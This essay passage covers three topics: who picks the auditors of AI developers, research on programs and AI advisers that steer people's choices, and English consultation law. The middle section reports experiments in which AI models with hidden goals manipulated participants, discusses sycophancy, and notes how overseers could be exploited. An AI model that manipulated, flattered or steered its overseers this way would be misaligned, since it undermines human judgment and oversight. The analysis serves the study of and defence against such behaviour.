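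| | Plant picks and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

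Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it was working under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms taking part. The parents in Armstrong and colleagues' example are also too simple a model of auditors, because each parent has a fixed opinion and the child can only pick between them. An auditor's report can depend on who is paying, so a plant that hires its own auditor may not need to find a lenient one.

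Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group, mainly because water pollution fell. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

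Duflo and colleagues introduced the new arrangement as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for favourable ones. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired. Random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. There is some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began.

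### Who picks the auditors of AI developers

AI developers in the United States have promised to let outsiders audit them, mostly on terms that resemble the old arrangement in Gujarat. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended and reports to a committee of the company's own board.

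The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also leaves open how companies should fund the auditors and how much access to give them, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company can therefore comply with the accord while choosing and paying its own auditor. In Gujarat, the auditor at least had to send the report to a regulator.

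Anthropic had made a stronger promise on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, independent outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Six days later, the company chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

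On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for independence: AI developers should not own or govern the evaluators, evaluators should have no other significant business with developers, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

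The condition on payment may not achieve much by itself, because a developer can pay a fixed fee whatever the evaluator finds and still hire somebody else next year. In Gujarat, the hope of being rehired gave auditors a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentioned the results when agreeing the fee.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doesn't have this problem, because it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can ask METR to redact information only in narrow categories that they define in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

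These are much better terms than the auditors in Gujarat originally had. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. And although Anthropic isn't paying METR, it still chose METR. If the two fell out, METR would keep its funding but might lose its access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks all four are good choices but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

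A developer that picks credible evaluators can still limit what they examine. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Its first assessment for OpenAI covers a single training run, though the largest of its kind. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about OpenAI's internal models. Each report could be accurate about its subject and still leave out the most important problem.

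Apollo Research has some protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rules are stricter for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

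Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI fired three of them for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to answer their questions.

The companies do have a reason to choose evaluators with a reputation for toughness, because customers and politicians are more likely to believe them. The plants in Gujarat had little reason to care about credibility, since hardly anybody relied on their audits. Concern for credibility might explain why OpenAI's choices were good. That concern would work best when a developer expects a favourable report. A developer that expects bad news is more like the agent that asked neither parent, and a voluntary accord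 lets it narrow the next assessment or decline to renew.

### How much of the Gujarat reform would carry over

Anthropic's preference for pooled funding matches only one of the four parts of the Gujarat reform. Someone other than the developer would also have to assign the evaluator.

Random assignment is harder with AI developers because there are few evaluators to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while AI developers rely on a handful of small groups. Developers also have a legitimate reason to care who sees their secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. As a compromise, a developer could reject a limited number of evaluators on security grounds, and an outside body could draw at random from the rest.

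Back-checks would also be less informative. A second inspector in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, but there is no equivalent measurement of how safe an AI model is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research explains that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. If a second team repeated the first team's tests on the same version of a model, it would expose false reporting but wouldn't show whether they were the right tests.

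Finally, the plants in Gujarat had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could have their water and electricity cut off. About one in ten of the plants that submitted audits had lost a utility at least once in the year before the experiment. Under the White House accord, the developer's own board receives the report and is responsible for fixing the problems. The accord provides no penalty if the board does nothing, so better audits might reveal more about the risks without making developers reduce them.

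## Programs and AI advisers that steer people's choices

The position force works because magicians know which card most people will push forward. A program can learn such tendencies from records of people's choices, and it can train on a simulation before it is used to steer real people.

### Learning how people choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used three simple games to test whether a program could steer people's choices. In the first, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to give each square exactly 25 winning turns, so neither was better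 overall.

Dezfouli and colleagues built the program in two stages:

1. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an opponent. The network learned to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and results.
2. They had a second program play against this simulated person over and over. It scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target, and it gradually learned where to put the rewards.

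They then tried the program on 157 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The neural network kept track of each person's choices, and the second program used that record to place the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% you might expect from two equally good options.

The program could steer people because they saw only the result of the square they had chosen. In simulated games, it wasted the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, and put the target's rewards on turns when the player would probably choose the target. One simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square once without success, so the program put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it. Every smiley face was real, so the program, like the prosecutor,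 influenced only which truths people would discover.

The steering depended on a good model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program against Q-learning, a standard mathematical model of how people learn from rewards. The target's share was 58% when this program played against the simulated person, compared with 76% for the program trained on human data.

In the second game, people pressed the space bar when they saw a common "go" shape and held back when they saw a rare "no-go" shape. The program could change only the order of the shapes, not how many of each appeared. People made an average of 9.5 errors in 350 turns when the order was random and 11.7, about 23% more, when the program chose it. It put more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that nobody could prepare for them. The program had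 no information about the individual player. Someone who decides the order in which cases reach a reviewer might be able to increase the reviewer's errors in the same way.

In each of the third game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any amount with the program. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to pay back. One version of the program was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Another version was designed to equalize the two players' total earnings. The first version earned more than a partner that repaid at random, and the second produced a smaller gap in earnings. The same method can therefore be used to exploit people or to get them to cooperate, depending on the goal chosen by whoever controls the program.

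### A hunch against the models

The game with the two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They invited researchers to allocate 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 turns so that people would favour one option as strongly as possible. The schedule was the same for everybody in the static track, but could respond to each person's choices in the dynamic track.

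Dan and Loewenstein asked whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. In their simulations, a model did better only if it correctly described how the player learned. When the simulated player used Q-learning, a reward schedule fixed in advance and tuned to Q-learning led it to choose the target option 64% of the time. The figure was 53% for a schedule tuned to a different model and 55% for a simple rule of thumb, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end.

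More than 3,000 people took part in the competition. Accounts of who won seem to conflict. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the previous choice. But *Behind RaCaS*, by a member of a rival team, reports that the team's dynamic entry beat all the others, with 69.8% of choices going to the target. Both accounts could be right if the university is describing the static track, since Dan and Loewenstein planned to judge the static and dynamic tracks separately.

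The rival team, two doctoral students at the time, noticed that people who tested their reward schedules often claimed to have worked out the pattern. They therefore rewarded the target option in a regular pattern, with gaps that lengthened as a player kept choosing it, and made the pattern less predictable whenever the player strayed. This did about as well as the program that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained on 484 people. The team thinks it worked because players liked feeling that they understood the game, but it hasn't yet tested this against other explanations.

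The same team's best static schedule, which ignored the individual, got about 64%, not significantly different from the winner of that track. That was about 14 percentage points above chance, compared with 20 for the best entry. Adapting to each person may have added the other six points, though the two schedules also used different ideas.

### An adviser with a hidden goal

People in these games could base their choices only on the rewards, but an AI adviser can also give them arguments. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

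The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. People gave an opinion on a policy, divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. The funds and supplements were fictitious. About a third of the participants then read six cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of these people, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

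Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could do something free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and they could also put part of their bonus into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

The table shows how the model compared with the cards:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became surer of an existing view | Model did better | Model did better, especially when told to manipulate | Model did *worse* when not told to manipulate |
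| Changed sides | Model did better | Model did better | Model did better only when told to manipulate |
| Took a free step | Model did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Model did better | No clear difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The cards were biased too, so these comparisons measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, not the total effect of biased advice. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the weak result there. They were reviews from a focus group, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. People also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

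Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the experiments on health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to become surer of their views but more likely to act on them. In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

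Akbulut and colleagues also used another language model to count manipulative tactics in the conversations about policy. The eight tactics included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and a false sense of urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's messages when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy.

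People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. None of the individual tactics was significantly associated with what people did. The model may have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, so these correlations don't prove that guilt backfires. Still, they mean that a developer can't judge how persuasive a model is by counting its tactics.

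### Facts and personal tailoring

If tactics don't explain most of AI's persuasive effect, the arguments themselves may. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that the amount of factual content mattered most for persuasion, while personalization had only small effects. Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages an AI system had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings disagree partly because the studies define personalization differently.

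I think the evidence suggests that an adviser arguing about politics persuades people more by giving facts than by tailoring its arguments to them, and Dezfouli's results don't contradict this. A person choosing between two squares has no facts to consider, so a record of their habits is one of the few things a program can use. Even in that kind of task, most of the competition's effect didn't depend on adapting to individuals. People who worry about AI persuasion may therefore be paying too much attention to secret psychological profiles and too little to an adviser that knows many facts and can choose which to present.

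This is good news only if the facts are fairly selected. The prosecutor persuaded the judge with accurate test results, and an adviser with a hidden goal could likewise give ten true reasons for approving a model and leave out the two best reasons for refusing. Checking each statement would not expose the omissions, so someone would also have to look for what was missing, ideally by asking a second adviser to argue the other side.

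### Agreeing with what people already think

An adviser can also exploit a person's existing leaning by agreeing with it. Researchers call this sycophancy when an AI system does it to please its user. Developers often train models to give the answers people prefer, and people tend to like agreement. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that this training can inadvertently reward sycophantic answers, which reinforce users' views and may make them more dependent on the system.

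Sycophancy differs from the other cases because it can steer a choice without anyone wanting a particular result. It fits Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness, since training favours answers people like, whether or not those answers help them see the reasons for a choice.

The Google DeepMind experiments give some evidence of how well sycophancy can steer people. Some participants already leaned towards the side the model was promoting, so for them it acted much like a sycophant, giving them more arguments for what they already thought. On policy and finance, these people were more likely to become surer of their view than people who read the cards. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards. The experiments don't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because the model had a fixed goal and would have argued against the same people if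 they had leaned the other way. A true sycophant would also praise the user, and might change its position when the user did.

A made-up example shows why agreement can be dangerous even if the assistant never makes a false statement. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that an AI model is safe, and asks an assistant that she believes is right 80% of the time. If it agrees with her and she treats this as independent evidence, she becomes 86% sure:

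0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

But if the assistant agrees with whatever its user thinks, its agreement isn't evidence, and she should still be only 60% sure that the model is safe. If she had started out 60% sure that it was *unsafe*, the same mistake would have made her 86% sure of that. An organization that required 80% confidence could approve or refuse the same model depending on what the reviewer believed at the start.

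The reviewer can protect herself by not revealing her opinion when she asks. She can also ask twice in separate conversations, once as someone who favours release and once as someone who opposes it. If the assistant agrees both times, she knows to ignore it.

### Tampered advice

An honest assistant can also mislead people if somebody has tampered with it. *The Illusion of Choice* (2026), a workshop paper, compares a normal AI decision-support system with a manipulated one that slanted the evidence it presented. The decisions were artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers. Some of the choosers were people, and others were AI agents deciding on somebody's behalf.

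| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drop in accuracy due to manipulation | 50 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
| Corrected their first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| False alarms about manipulation | 30% | 48% |

The drops are maximums, so the typical harm may have been smaller. Only 60% of the people affected recognized the manipulation even after the researchers disclosed it, which is more worrying than the drops.

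False alarms make people's suspicions hard to use. Suppose 60% of people recognize a manipulated system and 30% wrongly suspect a normal one. If one system in ten is manipulated, out of 100 people, six would correctly report manipulation and 27 would report it wrongly, so fewer than one report in five would be justified. A company would waste most of its effort if it investigated every report, but it would lose its only warning if it ignored them.

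The AI agents lost less accuracy and were much better at changing their minds, which is a reason to hand them the decision. But if their false-alarm rate is the share of normal systems they wrongly flag, they would flag almost half of those systems. An agent would then be more useful for redoing a decision with fresh evidence than for deciding whether to trust a system.

### From paid participants to trained overseers

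None of these experiments tested people whose job is to oversee AI systems. Most participants were online workers doing short tasks for small payments. Those who played Dezfouli's games received 40 cents plus whatever they won. They had little reason to work out what the program was doing.

The experiments also removed some of the usual defences. Google DeepMind's participants couldn't know anything about the fictitious funds and supplements beforehand, and those in the policy experiments couldn't leave the browser window to check what they had read. A trained overseer can consult colleagues, run another test or wait until the next day. I expect all of these to reduce the effects, perhaps by a lot.

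But overseers have weaknesses of their own. Even experts are unsure how safe a new AI model is, and an adviser may know much more about the model than they do. An overseer who approves similar requests every day also leaves a long record of choices, which is what Dezfouli and colleagues needed to build their simulated person. The errors in the go/no-go game came from lapses of attention, which training doesn't eliminate. Tversky and Kahneman's results with physicians are another reason not to assume that expertise is enough protection.

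The experiments are therefore better evidence about which kinds of steering are possible than about how much that steering would change an overseer's decisions. A direct test would give trained reviewers real cases with known answers, let them use their usual checks, and compare the effect of an honest adviser with that of an adviser that has a hidden goal.

### Which defences worked

The best evidence for a defence against manipulation comes from Smith and colleagues, who tested warnings during a conversation. They had 488 Americans ask an AI system for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as steering people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens.

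After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then put a small label under each manipulative reply, showing whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. People could click to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the system was promoting. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the system's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

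These figures probably overstate how much people's views would shift in everyday use. Smith and colleagues used eight topics that had produced the largest shifts in earlier research, and let each person choose from those on which their beliefs were weakest and they were least confident. This is a sensible way to test a defence, because its effect is easier to detect when people's views would otherwise shift a lot.

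People with DISARM were less willing to act on the advice, but the warnings had a smaller effect on this than on trust in the system's intentions. Their confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points during the conversation, the same as in the other group. Of their messages, 40% contained no resistance. Fewer than one in 20 challenged the system's motives, while many more disputed its arguments.

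A larger problem is that DISARM displayed the tactic and goal the system had chosen when planning each reply, rather than detecting them. An overseer dealing with a real manipulative system wouldn't have this information. Smith and colleagues also tried to have a language model find the tactics from the text alone. They measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, but the language model scored no more than 0.11 with either of them.

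The experiment also had no honest adviser, so the results don't show whether people would have rejected good advice just as readily if DISARM had labelled it by mistake. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from the labels and how much from the opening notice. A notice alone would be much easier to provide, but if it appeared on every system, people might learn to ignore it or distrust all the systems.

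Telling a model to behave honestly seems a weaker defence. Google DeepMind's model used far fewer manipulative tactics when instructed not to deceive people, but it still promoted its hidden goal and was usually about as persuasive. Such an instruction may make the conversation more respectful without making the decision any more the user's own. Removing the hidden goal, or at least disclosing it, would do more to protect the user's choice.

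Overseers can also make themselves harder to predict. Someone who tossed a coin before each turn of Dezfouli's first game would choose the target half the time, whatever the program did, and would win 25 rewards on average. An overseer could toss a coin to decide which of an adviser's claims to check in full, though not to decide whether to release an AI model. Even a program with a record of all the overseer's past decisions couldn't predict which claims would be checked.

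## Public consultations with a preferred answer: the courts' rules and the UK's plan on AI and copyright

An overseer who distrusts an AI adviser can choose which of its claims to check. People who answer a public consultation have less protection, because the authority that asks for their views also words the questions, lists the options, summarizes the replies and makes the decision. Even if it has already made up its mind, it can hold the consultation and claim afterwards that it listened.

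English judges look at what the authority wrote and when to decide whether a consultation's outcome was fixed in advance, because they can't rely on whether people felt heard.

### The Gunning criteria

In 1985 a High Court judge quashed Brent council's decision to close two schools, because the council had not consulted people properly, particularly the parents. He accepted four requirements that a barrister, Stephen Sedley, had put to him:

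1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
3. It must give them adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take their responses into account when it finalizes the proposal.

Lawyers call these the Gunning criteria, after the case. The UK Supreme Court endorsed them in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), where Lord Wilson wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could reject or improve on them.

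A judge can easily read a leaflet and count the weeks people had to reply, but it is much harder to prove that officials had settled a proposal before consulting on it, or that they ignored the answers.

Lord Reed explained in the same case that the common law imposes no general duty on public authorities to consult, and that when they do have a duty, it usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice. But the Court of Appeal held in *Coughlan*, a case about the closure of a home for disabled people, that an authority that consults without being obliged to must still do it properly.

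### What Haringey told its residents

Council tax is a local tax on homes. Until April 2013, central government paid for a benefit that covered some or all of it for people on low incomes. The government then abolished the benefit, cut the funding by about 10% and told each council to design a replacement. Councils had to protect pensioners and consult people with an interest in the draft scheme. In Haringey, north London, about 36,000 households received the benefit, and 25,560 of them paid no council tax.

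In July 2012 a council official, Mr Ellicott, recommended closing the gap by cutting support for working-age claimants by about a fifth. He mentioned that the council could absorb the cost instead, but rejected this because services would suffer. The council's cabinet approved his plan, and the consultation opened at the end of August.

Haringey delivered a letter and a booklet by hand to every household that received the benefit. In the letter, Ellicott described a shortfall of up to £5.7 million and then wrote, in bold type, "This means that" the new scheme would directly affect the help given to anyone below pension age. The booklet used the same phrase and explained that claimants would lose about £1 in every £5 of support. Its first question was how far people agreed that the council should apply the government's cut equally to all working-age recipients. Another was whether some groups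 should keep their support even if others got less.

Haringey could instead have covered the shortfall by raising council tax, cutting services or spending some of its £76.8 million in reserves, but the booklet mentioned none of these options. If the council had adopted no scheme by the end of January 2013, the law would have kept support at its old level. About a quarter of England's 326 councils let that happen. Another third absorbed part of the cost and accepted a temporary government grant that limited how much the poorest households had to pay. The remaining 42%, including Haringey, passed on the whole cut.

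Haringey may have had good reasons. It later estimated that keeping the old level of support would have cost £3.8 million in the first year, or about 5% of its reserves. The gap would have returned every year, and reserves can be spent only once. But the council didn't make that argument to residents, so they had no chance to judge it.

The council's exchange with the Reverend Paul Nicolson, an anti-poverty campaigner, shows how the questions limited what counted as an answer. He opposed the whole plan because the poorest households couldn't afford about £300 a year. The council replied that it was unclear which group he wanted to protect and how he would make up the shortfall. He pointed out that other councils were absorbing the cut, and that nobody was being consulted about that "central issue".

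Of the 1,251 people who returned the questionnaire, 43% agreed with the first question and 44% disagreed. Only about ten responses suggested cutting services, and about eleven suggested raising council tax.

### Why it was unlawful

Haringey argued that the alternatives were obvious, and both the High Court and the Court of Appeal accepted this. Lord Wilson thought the tiny number of people who had mentioned them arguably suggested otherwise. That number isn't conclusive, since nobody consulted a comparable group using a document that listed the alternatives. His other two replies were stronger. Even if residents knew what the alternatives were, they couldn't have known why the council had rejected them, and he was still unsure of the reasons himself after reading the council's evidence. Haringey had also presented the cut to support as already decided, so people who did think of an alternative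 had reason to believe it was irrelevant.

The judges differed over what made this wrong. Lord Wilson relied mainly on fairness to the people affected, who were among the borough's poorest and stood to lose something they already had. Lord Reed thought this particular duty existed to let the public take part in the decision. In his view, the booklet "disguised the choice made by Haringey itself". On his reasoning, every resident could complain, including those who would have had to pay more tax under another scheme. Lord Kerr agreed with Lord Wilson, while Lady Hale and Lord Clarke saw very little difference between the two approaches and agreed with both.

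Either way, a council may consult on the option it prefers, and it needn't discuss the others at length. In a case like this one, it has to outline the realistic alternatives and give its main reasons for not choosing them. Birmingham, which also wanted to cut support, did this in a few lines. It told residents that it could keep the old level of support by raising council tax by about 4.4%, reducing services or doing some of both, and it asked which they would prefer. Lord Wilson called this fair.

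A consultation doesn't always have to mention rejected options. In a case about closing a court, the judges decided that people could respond sensibly without hearing about them. But the government lost a 2002 case over airport capacity in south-east England because it had consulted on expanding other airports and left out Gatwick.

### A victory without a new consultation

Two single mothers had originally asked the High Court to quash Haringey's scheme. When the Supreme Court ruled in October 2014, the scheme had been running for a year and a half, and working-age claimants had lost 19.8% of their support. The court declared that the consultation had been unlawful but refused to order another one. Lord Wilson thought an order would be disproportionate because the scheme would soon have run for two years and Haringey had no plans to revise it.

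The court therefore warned other councils without giving Haringey's claimants their money back. This is a weak deterrent, because an authority that leaves out an awkward option may keep its decision if the litigation takes long enough.

The consultation had some effect, since Haringey exempted disabled people from the cut after reading the responses. It seems to have been willing to reconsider who should bear the cost, but not whether claimants should bear it. Someone who compared only the draft and final schemes might have concluded that the process was open.

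### A leaning and a closed mind

Before the consultation, Haringey's cabinet member for finance had called the government's cut one of its "most appalling policies". Lord Wilson saw nothing wrong with that. English law allows predisposition, a leaning that evidence or argument could still change, but forbids predetermination, where the decision-maker's mind is already closed and the procedure can't change the result.

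*Bovis Homes Ltd v New Forest District Council* (2002) concerned a council's decision to include a developer's land in the New Forest Heritage Area. The judge wrote that a decision-maker with a closed mind has not weighed the relevant considerations as the law requires, even if it has gone through all of them. The reasoning then follows the decision, which makes the reasons "a sham".

Strong opinions don't prove that a decision-maker has closed its mind. In *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland* (2008), a planning committee had approved a large seafront development a few weeks before a local election. The council's ruling coalition supported the project, and its members on the committee voted for it. A High Court judge quashed the permission because they appeared to have made up their minds, but the Court of Appeal restored it. Voters elect councillors to pursue policies, so a court should expect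 them to have views and needs further evidence that they would not listen.

Parliament went further in section 25 of the *Localism Act 2011*, which stops a court from finding that a councillor had a closed mind "just because" the councillor had previously done something that indicated a view. *Taking a view* (Dobson, 2012) reports that many councillors had complained that their lawyers were stopping them from speaking out. According to the Act's official notes, a councillor who has campaigned on an issue can still discuss it and vote on it.

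It is less clear what should happen to a councillor who announces that nothing will change her vote. In the House of Lords, Lord Pannick proposed an amendment to the bill that would have made earlier signs of predisposition irrelevant but let courts give weight to earlier signs of *predetermination* (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 31st October 2011*, 2011). The final Act doesn't include this distinction. It would have been a sensible addition, because a court is unlikely to get better proof of a closed mind than a public promise to ignore the evidence.

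A 2014 case shows how generous the test can be. A committee chairman in Lichfield emailed members of his party telling them how to vote. The judge decided that section 25 covered the email because it wasn't "so strident" that the members no longer had a choice. She also relied on the wide-ranging debate that followed. Such a debate is some evidence of open minds, but President Johnson's meetings in July 1965 suggest that people can hold a serious-looking debate about something they have already decided.

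Announcing a leaning can even help. *Predetermination*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, describes a 2025 family case in which the Court of Appeal said that disclosing judges' provisional thinking may be "positively helpful", because the parties then know what they need to answer. The danger is reaching a settled decision before hearing all the relevant facts.

American courts have set a higher bar for disqualifying officials who write regulations. In 1979 a federal appeals court considered whether the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission could help make a rule on children's advertising after criticizing such advertising in public. It held that he should be disqualified only if there was clear and convincing evidence that he had an "unalterably closed mind".

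The US Supreme Court has been stricter about false reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question much earlier, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The court accepted that officials may arrive with preferences and have unstated reasons alongside stated ones, and that the evidence could have supported adding the question. But it sent the decision back because the official reason was contrived, and the government eventually dropped the question.

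### The government's plan for AI and copyright

Section 25 covers councillors, not ministers, but a minister who consults the public still has to follow the Gunning criteria. The UK's recent consultation on AI and copyright is a useful test of those criteria because the government said at the start which answer it preferred.

AI developers train models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of which are under copyright. From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the government asked whether developers should need permission to use them. It offered four options, and published a count of people's preferences in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

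| Option | What it would do | Respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 81% |
| 2 | Let developers use works for training with few or no restrictions | Very few |
| 3 | Let developers use works unless the owner opts out, and require transparency | 3% |

The government preferred option 3 in order to balance the interests of copyright owners and AI developers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026).

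The consultation documents could support a suspicion that ministers had already settled the answer. In the foreword to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister wrote that the consultation "sets out our plan". The online form in the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* asked people whether they agreed that option 3 was most likely to meet the government's objectives before asking which option they preferred.

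The objectives may have mattered more than the order of the questions. One was that developers should be able to use large volumes of online content "easily, lawfully and without infringing copyright". A law that requires a licence in every case can hardly allow that. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* confirms that the original assessment had already found that existing law failed to meet the objectives. Anyone who accepted the objectives had therefore accepted most of the case for some kind of exception.

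Option 3 came last on the list, but it was a middle course between stricter copyright and a broad exception, much like option C in the Vietnam paper. The government illustrated the broad exception, option 2, with the laws of the United States, Japan and Singapore. Some respondents objected that those laws contain real restrictions. Japan's exception, for example, doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. If option 2 was broader than the laws it was supposed to resemble, option 3 may have looked more moderate than it was.

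In the government's defence, it disclosed its preference, so opponents knew exactly what to argue against. Arguing would have been harder if it had hidden its preference behind neutral questions. It also included the existing law and a stricter one among the options, and invited people to explain their choice in their own words. It had said that it would go ahead with option 3 only if it was confident that the approach would meet its objectives.

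### What the replies can and can't show

If the wording was meant to steer people, it failed badly. MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025) reported an earlier count of only the online replies, in which 88% supported option 1 and 3% supported option 3. The government later added the preferences given in email replies, which lowered support for option 1 to 81% and left option 3 at 3%.

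These percentages don't measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part and most of them spoke for the creative industries. Many copied or adapted templates written by campaigning organizations or individuals, and the government counted each reply separately. The template writers were also preparers, because they chose the arguments, even if a musician who pasted in a template may have agreed with every word.

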